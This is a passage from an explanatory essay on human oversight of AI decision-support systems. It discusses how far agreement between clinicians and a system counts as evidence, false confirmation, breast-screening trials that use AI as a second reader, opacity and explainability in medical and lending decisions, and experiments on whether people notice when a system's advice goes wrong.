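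How much evidence an agreement provides depends on how often the person agrees with the system when it is right, compared with when it is wrong. If their errors are independent, she agrees with 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Her agreement is then four times as likely when the system is right, so it raises the odds in favor of the system's answer from 9 to 1 to 36 to 1. In the earlier example, she agrees with 82% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, so her agreement only about doubles the odds. Someone who copies the system agrees with all its answers, right or wrong, so her agreement adds no evidence and the odds stay at 9 to 1.

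People can also copy a system some of the time. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people in an online fact-checking experiment made less effort when they saw confident AI predictions. Their agreement with such a prediction is probably weaker evidence that it is correct than it seems.

Errors can overlap without any copying, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose half of the 1,000 cases are easy, with the person right in 95% of them and the system in 99%. The other half are hard, with the person right in 65% and the system in 81%. Their overall accuracies are still 80% and 90%. Even if their errors are independent within each half, both will be wrong in about 33 of the hard cases and almost none of the easy ones. When they agree, they are almost certainly right on an easy case but right only about 89% of the time on a hard one.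 The overall figure therefore overstates how reliable agreement is in the cases where a doctor most wants reassurance.

Pozzi and colleagues argue that a clinician and a system count as independent sources if they track different indicators, as when one examines the patient and the other analyses a scan. Using different evidence should reduce shared errors, but both will still miss a disease that shows up in neither the examination nor the scan. Agreement is also stronger evidence when there are many possible answers, since two people who are both wrong about a rash will often name different diseases, unless one wrong answer is especially tempting.

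### Whether agreements need checking too

Jongsma and Sand argue that a physician has to justify relying on a system's agreement just as she has to justify her decision after a disagreement. Two doctors may reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, or by coincidence. They can find out whether one opinion supports the other, and test each other's expertise, by discussing their reasons. A physician can't do this with an opaque system. Jongsma and Sand say that she must explain why the system's output counts as confirmation if she doesn't want to have her view naively confirmed.

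Pozzi and colleagues add that nobody has grounds for treating agreement and disagreement differently without knowing whether the person or the system is right. They criticize the rule of disagreement for using the system as a "confirmation machine".

Jongsma and Sand are right that agreement between a doctor and a system doesn't justify itself, but a record of past cases can supply much of the justification. If a hospital knows that its doctors and the system were right in 95% of similar cases where they agreed, the doctors have a reason to rely on that agreement even if nobody can reconstruct how the system reached its answer. They don't need a new justification for each patient unless something about the patient makes the record a poor guide.

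Not knowing who is right is a weaker argument, because a hospital can know where errors are concentrated without knowing which answers are wrong. Suppose the hospital follows the system's answer unless a check shows it is wrong, and checks always find the right answer. In the earlier example, the system is wrong in 60 of the 220 disagreements and 40 of the 780 agreements. The hospital would find about one error for every four disagreements it checked, and about one for every 20 agreements. If its staff have time for 220 checks, they will correct 60 errors by checking the disagreements, about 22 by checking cases at random, and about 11 by checking only agreements.

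This reply depends on how many errors the person and the system share. If the person shares all 100 of the system's errors, those errors are all among the 900 agreements, so checking the disagreements corrects none of them. With these accuracies, checking agreements becomes the better use of time once the person shares at least 88 of the system's errors. If she copies the system, they never disagree, so a rule of checking only disagreements leads to no checks.

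Even in the earlier example, checking only disagreements would miss the 40 shared errors. If a check always finds the right answer, checking an agreement is worthwhile when the harm from an error would be more than about 20 times the burden of the check. The harm is surely that large before an amputation, but it may not be for a routine scan.

Jongsma and Sand suggest that the extra work of checking every case may be a good reason to reject the rule of disagreement. They worry less about simple tasks such as judging skin cancer by sight, where the link between what the system measures and the disease is fairly well understood. They also want physicians to watch for a decline in a system's accuracy.

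One way to do that is to check a random sample of agreements. In the earlier example, a second physician who reread 100 agreed cases without seeing the agreed answer should find about five errors, or about 11 if the overlap were complete. One sample of 100 could easily be misleading, but the hospital would learn which situation it was in by combining several.

### False confirmation

In *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues warn of false confirmation, where the person and the system agree on a wrong answer. They therefore consider the rule of disagreement, under which a physician consults a colleague only when the system disagrees, dangerous. But they also think it impractical to consult a second physician every time. They propose that the physician in charge decide whether to ask a colleague, after either an agreement or a disagreement, based on the uncertainty,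 the stakes and the patient's wishes.

A false confirmation, in which the system agrees with a person who is already wrong, does harm if it stops her from finding her mistake. She might otherwise have ordered another test or watched more closely whether the treatment was working. The agreement doesn't by itself make her decision worse, because she was wrong before the system agreed. So it matters how often both are wrong, and also whether agreement makes people more confident and less likely to check.

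The main evidence is a small study in Rosenbacke's *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025). Eleven physicians, thinking aloud, diagnosed 10 children who possibly had recurrent ear infections, first alone, then with a system's diagnosis, and then with an explanation as well. Rosenbacke had set the system to be wrong in 40% of cases. In 22% of the diagnoses, the physician and the system agreed on a wrong answer, and the physicians accepted the system's agreement every time without questioning it. Adding the explanation led them to question a shared wrong answer in only one case out of 48. One physician, who had taken the match as proof that she was right, said, "I don't change anything where I was right from the beginning. That seems foolish."

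The 22% figure partly reflects the error rate that Rosenbacke chose, so it isn't an estimate for ordinary practice. He also reports that false confirmations accounted for over two-thirds of all errors in the study. That share rises as people get better at handling disagreements. If they always chose the right side, every remaining error would be a false confirmation, so a high share is less alarming than it sounds. In a separate reanalysis of 4,512 melanoma diagnoses by 109 clinicians, he again found that false confirmations made up a large share of the errors.

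Rosenbacke and his co-authors estimate how common false confirmation might be elsewhere by multiplying the physician's error rate by the system's. If the physician is right 80% of the time and the system 90%, the result is 2%, which matches the 20 cases in the table for independent errors. The estimate is too low if the physician and the system tend to make errors on the same cases.

Even so, the top of their suggested range for clinical practice, 5% to 30%, seems too high. A rate of 30% requires, for example, a physician who is right 40% of the time and a system that is right 50% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, tossing a coin would do at least as well as either. Such low accuracy is more plausible when there are many possible diagnoses, but then two wrong answers will often differ, so neither will confirm the other.

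There is less evidence on confidence. The ear study didn't measure it, and Rosenbacke and his co-authors say only that agreement can "seemingly" increase it. They compare the physicians' behaviour to confirmation bias, the habit of accepting evidence for what one already believes without looking for evidence against it.

Some increase in confidence is still reasonable. A doctor in the earlier example should go from 80% to about 95% confidence when the system agrees with her. She will then be too confident in 40 of the 780 agreements, but she has reasoned correctly with what she knew. She would be biased if her confidence rose by more than the overlap between her errors and the system's justifies, or if she ignored signs that the case was unusually hard. To show this bias, researchers would need to record her confidence before and after she sees the output, and compare it with cases where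 she gets no advice.

Rosenbacke and his co-authors suggest a pop-up message reminding doctors that a system can be wrong when it agrees with them. They know of no evaluation of this idea but say it is unlikely to do harm. In the earlier example, the message would appear in 780 of 1,000 cases, and 740 of those would contain no mistake. Doctors would be more likely to read a message that appeared only for hard cases.

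### A system as the second reader

Breast screening in England already uses agreement between readers to save work. Two people read each mammogram, and cases they disagree on go to arbitration, where readers decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. If a system replaces the second reader, the service needs only one person for most scans. This is attractive in the UK, which has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs.

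A radiologist who doesn't see the system's output can't copy it, so her agreement with the system is better evidence than agreement with marks already on her screen. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, distinguishes this arrangement from using a system to triage scans and from showing its marks to both radiologists as they read.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test of this arrangement to include arbitration, reported in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. They selected 50,000 women from two London screening centres and analysed the scans of 45,602. They kept the original first reader's decision for each woman and paired it either with the original second reader's decision or with the output of a Google program. Working in pairs, 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 cases from the two versions.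 One centre sends only disagreements to arbitration, while the other sends every recall, even if both readers agree on it. At both centres, a scan that both readers call normal gets no further check.

| | Two human readers | One reader and the program |
|---|---|---|
| Screening reads | 91,204 | 45,602 |
| Cases sent to arbitration | 3,449 | 5,283 |
| Women recalled | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 7.6 | 7.8 |
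| Share of all cancers detected | 48.0% | 49.2% |

The differences in recall and detection may be due to chance, but the study gives good evidence that the program did not make detection much worse. The share of cancers detected looks low because the total includes cancers that appeared between screenings or at the next round three years later. The study was retrospective, so it didn't affect the women's care. Google employees were among the researchers, though public money funded the work.

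The program couldn't process 8.7% of the scans from the original 50,000 women, for example because of implants. These would still need two human readers, so the real fall in screening reads is about 46%. Arbitrations also rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, and by 22% at the other. Warren and colleagues estimated a 40% saving in reading time, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single read. With the same assumption, their published counts give only about 34%. A related study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, estimated a 32% saving.

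Warren and colleagues' data also show that the first reader's errors overlapped less with the program's than with the second human reader's. Based on the study's percentages, the two human readers both passed as normal about 320 of the 723 women who had cancer or developed it during the follow-up. The first reader and the program both passed about 250.

That was partly because the program flagged more women altogether, including many healthy ones. It also sometimes marked the wrong place in women whose cancers appeared later. Before arbitration, it flagged 27% to 29% of these women but marked the right place in only about 15%. When a reader and a program both recall a woman, they may therefore be responding to different spots, which is the kind of coincidence that worries Jongsma and Sand.

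Arbitration removed most of the gain. The reader and the program together had flagged about 70 more women with cancer than the two human readers had, but after arbitration they had recalled only about nine more. The arbitrators correctly rejected 2,307 of the program's recalls of healthy women, but they also rejected its recalls of 93 women with cancer. The researchers knew where the cancer was for 84 of the 93, and in 24 of these the program had marked it correctly with no stray marks. Three-quarters of the 93 had earlier scans, which the arbitrators could see and the program didn't use. The arbitrators may have rejected some recalls because they saw no change since the earlier scan.

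The results give some support to checking disagreements first. About 6.7% of the arbitrated cases were women with cancer, compared with about 0.6% of the scans that the first reader and the program both called normal. Rereading all of those normal-rated scans would take nearly 40,000 reads, most of the number the program saved. But about 250 of the women whose scans were rated normal had cancer, and better arbitration would not help them. Some of their cancers may not have been visible yet.

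Retrospective studies can't show whether readers would become more or less careful if they knew that a program was the only other reader. The Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD tested this arrangement in practice. According to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, replacing one of two radiologists with a program led to 4% more detected cancers, with a 95% confidence interval from no change to 9% more.

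The better-known MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that cancers appeared between screenings in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 per 1,000 without it. This difference could be due to chance. MASAI also didn't simply replace the second reader with a program, so it doesn't settle whether doing that is safe.

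A much larger British trial, EDITH, will test whether most scans need only one specialist. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* says that nearly 700,000 women will take part. NDTV's *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier?* says that the program grades the scans before the specialists review them in one group and examines them afterwards in another. If specialists in the first group can see the grades, their agreement with the program will be weaker evidence than agreement in the second group.

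A program can also recheck scans that people have already passed, which makes agreements much less work to check. In the GEMINI study, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a program reread scans after routine double reading, and the reviews that followed found 11 more cancers. Four had already been through arbitration. In the other seven, both readers had presumably called the scan normal, and under the usual rules nobody would have looked at it again.

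## What an unexplained system keeps people from knowing

Dr. Parker may never find out why PE-TER recommends a full dose of anticoagulant. Philosophers call such a system opaque. Under the most cited definition, which Paul Humphreys gave in 2009, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't know everything about it that bears on whether to trust its result. It is essentially opaque to her if human limits prevent her from ever knowing all of those things. A large neural network is probably essentially opaque to everyone, because nobody can follow the millions of calculations behind a single output.

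On this definition, a system can be opaque to a doctor and less so to the engineer who built it. In practical terms, Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) treats a system as opaque when the person responsible can't inspect its steps in time to decide. Opacity is then a trade-off between the benefit of an output and the effort of inspecting how it was produced. The essay adds that human minds are often opaque to one another in the same sense. *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* (Alvarado, 2021) notes that most accounts trace opacity to people's limits, such as a lack of technical skill.

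*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity. Companies and governments keep some systems secret. Many people lack the training to understand a system even if they can see its code. And some machine learning systems are so large and complex that even experts can't follow them. The remedies differ, because disclosure ends secrecy without making a complex system easier to understand. A loan officer with an unexplained credit score may face all three.

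Humphreys's definition is very broad. Few doctors know everything relevant about how a laboratory analyses blood, and hardly anyone objects to that. So it matters what a person's ignorance of a system prevents her from doing.

### Four kinds of ignorance

People who complain that a system is opaque may have any of four things in mind.

| What she may not know | What could tell her | What she may still not know |
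|---|---|---|
| Whether this output is right | A further test, or doing the task herself | Why the system gave it |
| Why the system gave it | An account of which inputs mattered and how | Whether it is right |
| When the system fails | A record of its errors by type of case | Whether this case is one of the failures |
| What reasons to give the person affected | Facts and rules that justify the decision | Whether they had anything to do with the output |

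*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a program in Copenhagen that listens to emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher when it classifies a call as a cardiac arrest. The program doesn't explain its alerts, but its developers know that it has trouble with dialects and accents, so a dispatcher can learn something about when it fails without learning why it gave a particular alert. She may also find out from the ambulance crew whether the alert was right.

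Someone can know why a system gave an output without knowing whether the output is right. If a loan officer learns that an applicant's score is low because he moves house often, she still doesn't know whether he would repay. The cause of an output may also be a bad reason for a decision. For example, an applicant's postcode might explain his low score but not justify refusing him a loan.

### What an overseer needs to know

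Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, which is also the aim that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act gives it. They argue that an overseer needs four things to do this. She needs causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects, which a broken stop button doesn't give her. She needs epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation in which she has to decide. She needs self-control, so that she can choose any of the actions open to her and carry it out. She loses it if, for example, she gets so bored watching a fleet of self-driving cars that her mind wanders. Finally, she needs fitting intentions. A racist who supervises a university admissions system may have the other three and use them to push down applicants of colour.

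To have epistemic access, the person overseeing a system may need to understand what it is doing, what could go wrong, how she could intervene and what would happen if she did. But Sterz and colleagues don't ask for perfect knowledge. A worker who sees a robot arm swinging towards a colleague should press the stop button even if she doesn't know why the arm is moving. Explanations are also only one way to improve epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues mention training on past errors, expertise in the task, and judging a case before seeing the system's output. A person who has a few seconds to respond to a warning may have no time for an explanation.

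The word "sufficient" is deliberately vague in the definition, because overseeing a factory robot requires different knowledge from overseeing an admissions system. That is sensible, but it means the definition doesn't specify how much explanation an overseer needs. Somebody has to work that out for each system, based on the harm it could do and the actions the overseer could take.

*Don't blame me* (2026) suggests that people connect power with knowledge. In its experiment involving a drone crash, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These feelings don't show how much either group actually knew. The paper also suggests that limits on what an overseer can know may matter less when oversight is mainly meant to improve performance. That seems doubtful, since a person who can't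 tell good outputs from bad ones can't raise accuracy above what the better of the two, person or system, would achieve alone.

### The argument from opacity

Hildt argues that the only choice left to people using a black box, a system whose workings they can't understand, is whether to rely on it.

1. To reduce errors, an overseer must be able to tell right outputs from wrong ones.
2. If the system gives no explanation, she has only its overall accuracy and her own view of the case to go on.
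3. Neither of these shows whether this output is one of the system's mistakes.
4. So she can accept or reject the output, but she can't assess it.

Requiring the person overseeing the system to tell right outputs from wrong ones is fair if she only has to do so often enough to reduce harm. Requiring her to recognise every error would be too strict, because nobody can do that with a human colleague's work either.

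In many workplaces, an overseer has more to go on than the system's overall accuracy and her own view. A hospital, for example, may have a record of the system's errors by type of case, and she may be able to redo the system's work. Faas and colleagues asked people with experience in psychology or computer science to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each, and a sample solution to compare them with. Many checked every test, which let them assess the grades without an explanation, but they found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted to know more about the system's abilities and how it reached its grades. Redoing everything also takes up most of the time that the system was supposed to save.

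The claim that neither source of information can identify a mistake is the most important step in the argument, but it is too strong. Suppose a program is right about 900 of 1,000 scans, and that 50 of the 100 scans it gets wrong are blurred, compared with only 45 of the 900 it gets right. When a doctor sees a blurred scan, the program's output is slightly more likely to be wrong than right (50 cases out of 95). When she sees a sharp one, the chance of an error is only about 5.5% (50 out of 905). By combining the program's record with what she can see, she can assess a particular output without knowing how the program produced it.

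A doctor may also have information about the patient that the system wasn't given, but to use it properly she has to know that the system lacked it. Suppose a system puts a patient's risk of a serious bleed at 20%, and the doctor knows that he has bled before, which triples the odds. If the system didn't have this information, she should raise the risk to about 43%. If it did, and weighed it properly, she should leave the risk at 20%. A list of the system's inputs would tell her which information it had, even if nobody could explain how it combined them. But if the earlier bleed is on the list, the system's opacity still keeps her from judging whether it gave the bleed enough weight, and so from assessing the output.

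The argument is strongest when the person and the system have the same evidence. The Copenhagen dispatchers heard the same calls as the program. In a study of recorded calls, the program recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, and did so faster. In a later randomised trial on live calls, its alerts did not significantly increase the number of arrests dispatchers identified. According to Hildt, the dispatchers and the program missed the same patients, though the program missed fewer. So a dispatcher who doubted an alert probably had little independent evidence to check it against. Hildt thinks the lack of explanation may have made dispatchers reluctant to rely on the alerts, but notes that nobody has studied their reasons. The program's many false alarms could also have made them reluctant.

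An overseer who can't judge an alert can look for more evidence before accepting or rejecting it. A dispatcher, for example, can ask the caller another question about the patient's breathing. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues that decision support usually narrows the choice to accepting or rejecting because it presents a recommendation and then defends it. He proposes that the person name the options she is considering and that the system give evidence for and against each. He says this suits decisions where she has time to explore, which rules out most emergency calls. The evidence may also come from a model she can't inspect, so his design gives her more to examine but doesn't remove the opacity.

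A narrower version of the argument still holds despite these objections. Without an explanation, an overseer will tend to miss errors that show up only in how the system reached its output, though she can still catch those that show up in the system's record or in what she can find out about the case.

In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than simpler models did, but gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. Patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the predictions to decide who needed intensive care might have withheld it from patients who needed it to survive. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the danger, because the predictions matched what had happened to past patients. The researchers preferred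 a less accurate model whose weights they could read and correct.

### Medicines that nobody fully understands

The philosopher Alex John London interprets this example differently. He thinks the network accurately predicted who would die under normal care, and that the mistake would be to use it for the separate question of who needs care most. Hospitals can avoid this mistake by using a system only for decisions it has been tested on. That is good advice, but a hospital has to notice that the two questions differ before it can follow it, and seeing how asthma affected the model's predictions would help.

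Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable and found no consensus or trend towards one. They treat London as the figurehead of those who think it need not be. They place Luciano Floridi, who wants to add explicability to the four traditional principles of medical ethics, on the other side.

London pointed out in 2019 that doctors often don't know why their treatments work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still don't know exactly how lithium stabilises mood. Surgeons also long preferred radical mastectomy because of a plausible theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was wrong. London concluded that careful testing is a better reason for trust than an explanation. If a hospital chooses a less accurate system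 because it can explain its outputs, some patients will be harmed by mistakes that the more accurate system would have avoided.

One reply is that a doctor who prescribes lithium may not know how it works, but she knows why she chose it for this patient, and she might decide against it if he were unlike the people in the trials. When an opaque system makes a diagnosis, she doesn't know what it was based on. Blackman and Veerapen answer that she can compare her patient with the people in the system's training data, as she would with participants in a drug trial. She can do this if the developers publish that information, but only for characteristics they recorded.

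Another reply is that aspirin works the same way from one year to the next, while a system's accuracy can change. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine a system that has learned to expect severe cancers in patients who live near a toxic factory. The system is right at first, but if the factory later closes and the extra risk disappears, it may keep giving these patients diagnoses that are too serious, and some may have unnecessary surgery. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials could reveal this overtreatment, but that is an argument for more testing, which London also wants. The better argument for explanation is that a doctor who saw the postcode among the reasons for a diagnosis, and knew the factory had closed, could object straight away.

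Systems can also fail when used in a new place. Blackman and Veerapen quote critics who describe a program for detecting diabetic eye disease that did better than experts during training, but couldn't grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. The staff found this out without needing to understand the program. Blackman and Veerapen argue that such failures generally come from poor data and testing, and that a system can give a reasonable-looking explanation for a wrong answer.

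London's claim assumes a trade-off between accuracy and explanation, but the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin denies that opaque models necessarily predict better than ones people can understand. If an understandable model predicts just as well, a hospital doesn't have to choose between the two. Even when an opaque model is more accurate, London still needs to show that the extra accuracy benefits patients, and the Copenhagen trial suggests that it may not.

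### Can reliability replace explanation?

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) develops a theory, called computational reliabilism, of when a doctor may believe an output that nobody can explain. The doctor is justified in believing it if the system is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. If a program that calculates chemotherapy doses is reliable, for instance, she may believe that the dose it gives is right. To show that a system is reliable, its developers can compare its results with known solutions and experimental data, and check that the results don't depend on some quirk of the model. The record of earlier systems and the judgement of experts are also evidence of reliability.

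Durán and Jongsma think explanations can't solve this problem, because an explanation of an opaque system usually comes from a second program. A doctor who trusts that explanation needs some reason to think it is accurate. If she can't inspect the second program either, she has the same problem with it as with the first.

An Alzheimer's study that Hildt describes lends some support to this worry. Shad and colleagues trained three neural networks to classify brain scans, and each was right more than 82% of the time. They then used LIME, a tool that estimates which features contributed to an output. The brain regions it picked out overlapped only partly across the three networks. The networks may have relied on different regions, or LIME may have misidentified the regions some of them used. A doctor who sees a single highlighted scan can't tell which.

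But the problem doesn't arise for a system simple enough to need no second program to explain it. When there is a second program, researchers can change the first system's inputs and test whether the explanation predicts its behavior. An explanation that passes such tests comes from a reliable process, so reliabilists have no reason to reject it. Véliz and colleagues also point out that Durán and Jongsma seem to contradict themselves, since they deny that trust requires transparency but elsewhere call transparency necessary for establishing reliability.

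Durán and Jongsma accept that being justified in believing an output is not the same as being justified in acting on it. In one of their examples, a system reliably detects that a premature baby has an increased risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, and others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups could say they were putting safety first, and the system's reliability doesn't settle which is right.

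This separation is harder to keep when the output is a recommendation. Véliz and colleagues imagine a system that recommends chemotherapy. The recommendation may depend on a judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth, and neither the doctor nor the patient can find out whether it does. Durán and Jongsma would have the system list several suitable treatments with their risks and side effects. That would help, although ranking the treatments still requires some view of what matters. The system could avoid much of the problem by estimating the chances of survival and of each side effect, and leaving the patient to weigh them.

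Reliabilism also has trouble with disputed cases. In the earlier example of 1,000 imaginary cases, the system is right 90% of the time, but only 73% of the time when it disagrees with the person (160 of 220 cases). A doctor who settles a disagreement by pointing to the 90% is using the wrong figure. A reliabilist can accept this and ask for the system's record in similar disputes or, more narrowly, in similar disputes about blurred scans. With enough such records, reliability could settle many individual cases.

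A hospital soon runs out of past cases when it tries to measure a system's accuracy for each type of patient. If the system is right about 90% of the time for some type, the hospital needs about 140 cases to estimate that figure to within 5 percentage points. If five yes-or-no characteristics affect the system's accuracy, there are 32 types of patient, and the hospital needs about 4,500 cases even if all the types are equally common. With ten characteristics, it needs over 140,000. An explanation would therefore be most valuable for an unusual patient, for whom there is hardly any record. Whether it would help depends on its accuracy and on how well the doctor uses it, and experiments give mixed results on the second point.

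### A refused loan

Reliability is a reason for an official to trust a system, but the person who receives the decision may want something else. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) objects that research on human control of AI usually centres on the professional, and asks whether the person subject to a decision can understand and question it.

In an invented case, Ms. Novak applies for a loan to buy a van for her business. The lender's system adds up points and refuses anyone with fewer than 560. She has 540. The lender tells her only that she didn't meet its criteria. The table shows how the system scored her.

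| Item in her file | Points | Her score without this penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 520 | |
| Steady income | +70 | |
| Two years in business | +30 | |
| Card balance at 85% of its limit | −25 | 565 |
| Missed payment last year | −45 | 585 |
| Recent change of address | −10 | 550 |
| Total | 540 | |

The missed payment in Ms. Novak's file belongs to another woman with the same name. Ms. Novak knows that she has never missed a payment, but not that one counted against her. A loan officer who reviews the refusal can see the missed payment but has no reason to doubt it. Together they know enough to find the mistake, but neither can find it alone. If the lender gave Ms. Novak its reasons, she could tell the officer what was wrong. The lender owes applicants its reasons, and giving them can also improve oversight.

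The lender could instead give her what researchers call a counterfactual explanation, which tells her what would have changed the result. It might truthfully say that she would have got the loan if she had paid down her card. She could spend six months paying it down, apply again and succeed. But she would never learn about the other woman's missed payment, which would still be in her file the next time she needed credit. Ji describes a philosophical view that people should have a lasting ability to reverse unfavourable decisions across different circumstances, not just in one. The advice about the card does not meet that standard.

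Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) bases people's claim to be given reasons on an interest she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to represent their interests to those who make decisions about them, and to pursue those interests within institutions they often can't avoid. Ms. Novak needs to know the lender's rules so she can plan her next application, and how the lender applied them to her so she can object to its decision on this one.

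Some applicants would game the lender's rules if they knew them, for example by hiding a debt, so the lender has a reason to keep them secret. But it could still list the items that counted against her without revealing how many points each one took off, and that would be enough for her to find the mistake. She can't follow the scoring because the lender keeps it secret. Anyone who had the rules could work through them with a pencil, so better methods for explaining neural networks wouldn't help her.

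A more general objection, which Durán and Jongsma take from Zerilli and colleagues, is that people shouldn't hold AI to a higher standard than human decision-makers, whose thinking nobody can inspect either. This is a good objection to demanding a full account of how a system works. But a loan officer who refuses Ms. Novak can tell her that she missed a payment, and she can prove him wrong if she didn't. She needs a reason she can check, not a full account of his thinking. A lender using a neural network could meet the same standard if it had facts and rules of its own that justified the refusal, but a score alone would give her nothing to dispute.

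A patient might reasonably prefer an opaque system that is right more often, because she and her doctor both want the right diagnosis. Ms. Novak and her lender don't share a goal in the same way. The lender wants profitable loans, and it can make them while turning away some people who would have repaid. Its records won't show how often it does so, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

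## Whether people can tell good advice from bad, with and without explanations

A hospital that can't explain its system's outputs may still hope its doctors will notice if the system starts to fail. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this with heart sounds in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. The study describes its 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal with a system's advice. The researchers had chosen the system's answers themselves, but told participants it had been 96% accurate in testing. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as an extra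 sign that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of ten to 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the system would have done alone, so their oversight lowered accuracy. In the other three they did better than the system but worse than people working without it, so its advice lowered accuracy. Half of the participants classified each sound before seeing the advice, which provided the measure of unaided accuracy. That accuracy did not fall significantly across the blocks, so the later recordings were probably no harder, and the mismatched pictures don't seem to have misled people on their own.

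Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said they had noticed.

Yet physicians could have noticed the problem by counting how often the system contradicted them. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time on her own. A system that is 96% accurate should contradict her about twice in ten recordings. A system that is always wrong contradicts her whenever she is right, or about eight times in ten. If the advertised accuracy were true, eight or more contradictions would occur by chance in fewer than one block of ten in 5,000. Because the questions were yes-or-no, a physician who worked out that the advice was always wrong could have scored 100% by giving the opposite answer.

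But people may also conclude that they are bad at the task if the system contradicts them eight times in ten. Participants lost confidence in their own answers sooner than they lost trust in the system, and Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% made participants question their own judgement. That doubt was reasonable at first for anyone who believed the figure.

Few real systems would collapse this fast, and a doctor would find a slower decline harder to spot. But a hospital can count how often all its doctors disagree with the system, and a rise in that count might show up long before any one doctor was sure of the decline. Schlicker and colleagues also think hospitals and developers may be better placed to detect malfunctions than physicians treating patients under time pressure.

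### Learning from what happens to patients

The published procedure for the heart-sound experiment mentions no feedback, so participants probably never learned which of their answers were right. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) did give physicians feedback. In two online experiments, 223 people who said they worked as doctors each treated 60 imaginary patients for an imaginary disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug, then immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because patients in both groups had the same chance of recovery.

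At the end, the physicians rated how effective the drug was for each group, from 0 to 100. The researchers defined the correct rating as the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
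| "Less sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Right answer for both groups | 50 | 0 |

Patients did worse in Experiment 1 because physicians believed the labels. A typical physician left about 13 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated, and about seven more of those patients would have recovered if given the drug.

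The labels also affected what physicians could learn. In the same experiment, a typical physician left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients do without the drug. The bail judges' decisions hid outcomes in much the same way. The physician could still have compared the patients she treated in the two groups, about 27 and 17 people. But groups that small often differ by 10 or 15 percentage points by chance, so she could reasonably have been unsure whether the labels were right.

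The mistake in Experiment 2 is harder to excuse. A typical physician treated about 35 patients and left about 25 untreated, and roughly 70% of each group recovered. That is enough evidence to seriously doubt the claim that the drug raises the recovery rate by 50 points or more.

Some physicians may have judged the treatment's effectiveness by how many treated patients recovered, ignoring the untreated ones. Their ratings for the "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, which is the answer this mistake would produce. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern among the general public in earlier experiments that did not describe the labels as coming from AI, and in Experiment 1 the physicians' attitudes to AI made no significant difference. The new experiments had no group with a human expert's labels, or with no labels, so they don't show that physicians defer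 to AI in particular.

People can also fail to recognise good advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart scans, half from patients with a severely narrowed valve. A program correctly gave all the severe cases a high probability. Without the program, the cardiologists' misdiagnosis rate for severe disease was 20.6%. With it, they read faster and more consistently, but the misdiagnosis rate fell only slightly. Most errors involved patients with a smaller pressure difference across the valve than is usual in severe disease, and these errors persisted even though the program indicated the right diagnosis.

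### Explanations that people can check

An explanation could help people accept good advice and reject bad advice by giving a reason they can check, such as the missed payment in Ms. Novak's file.

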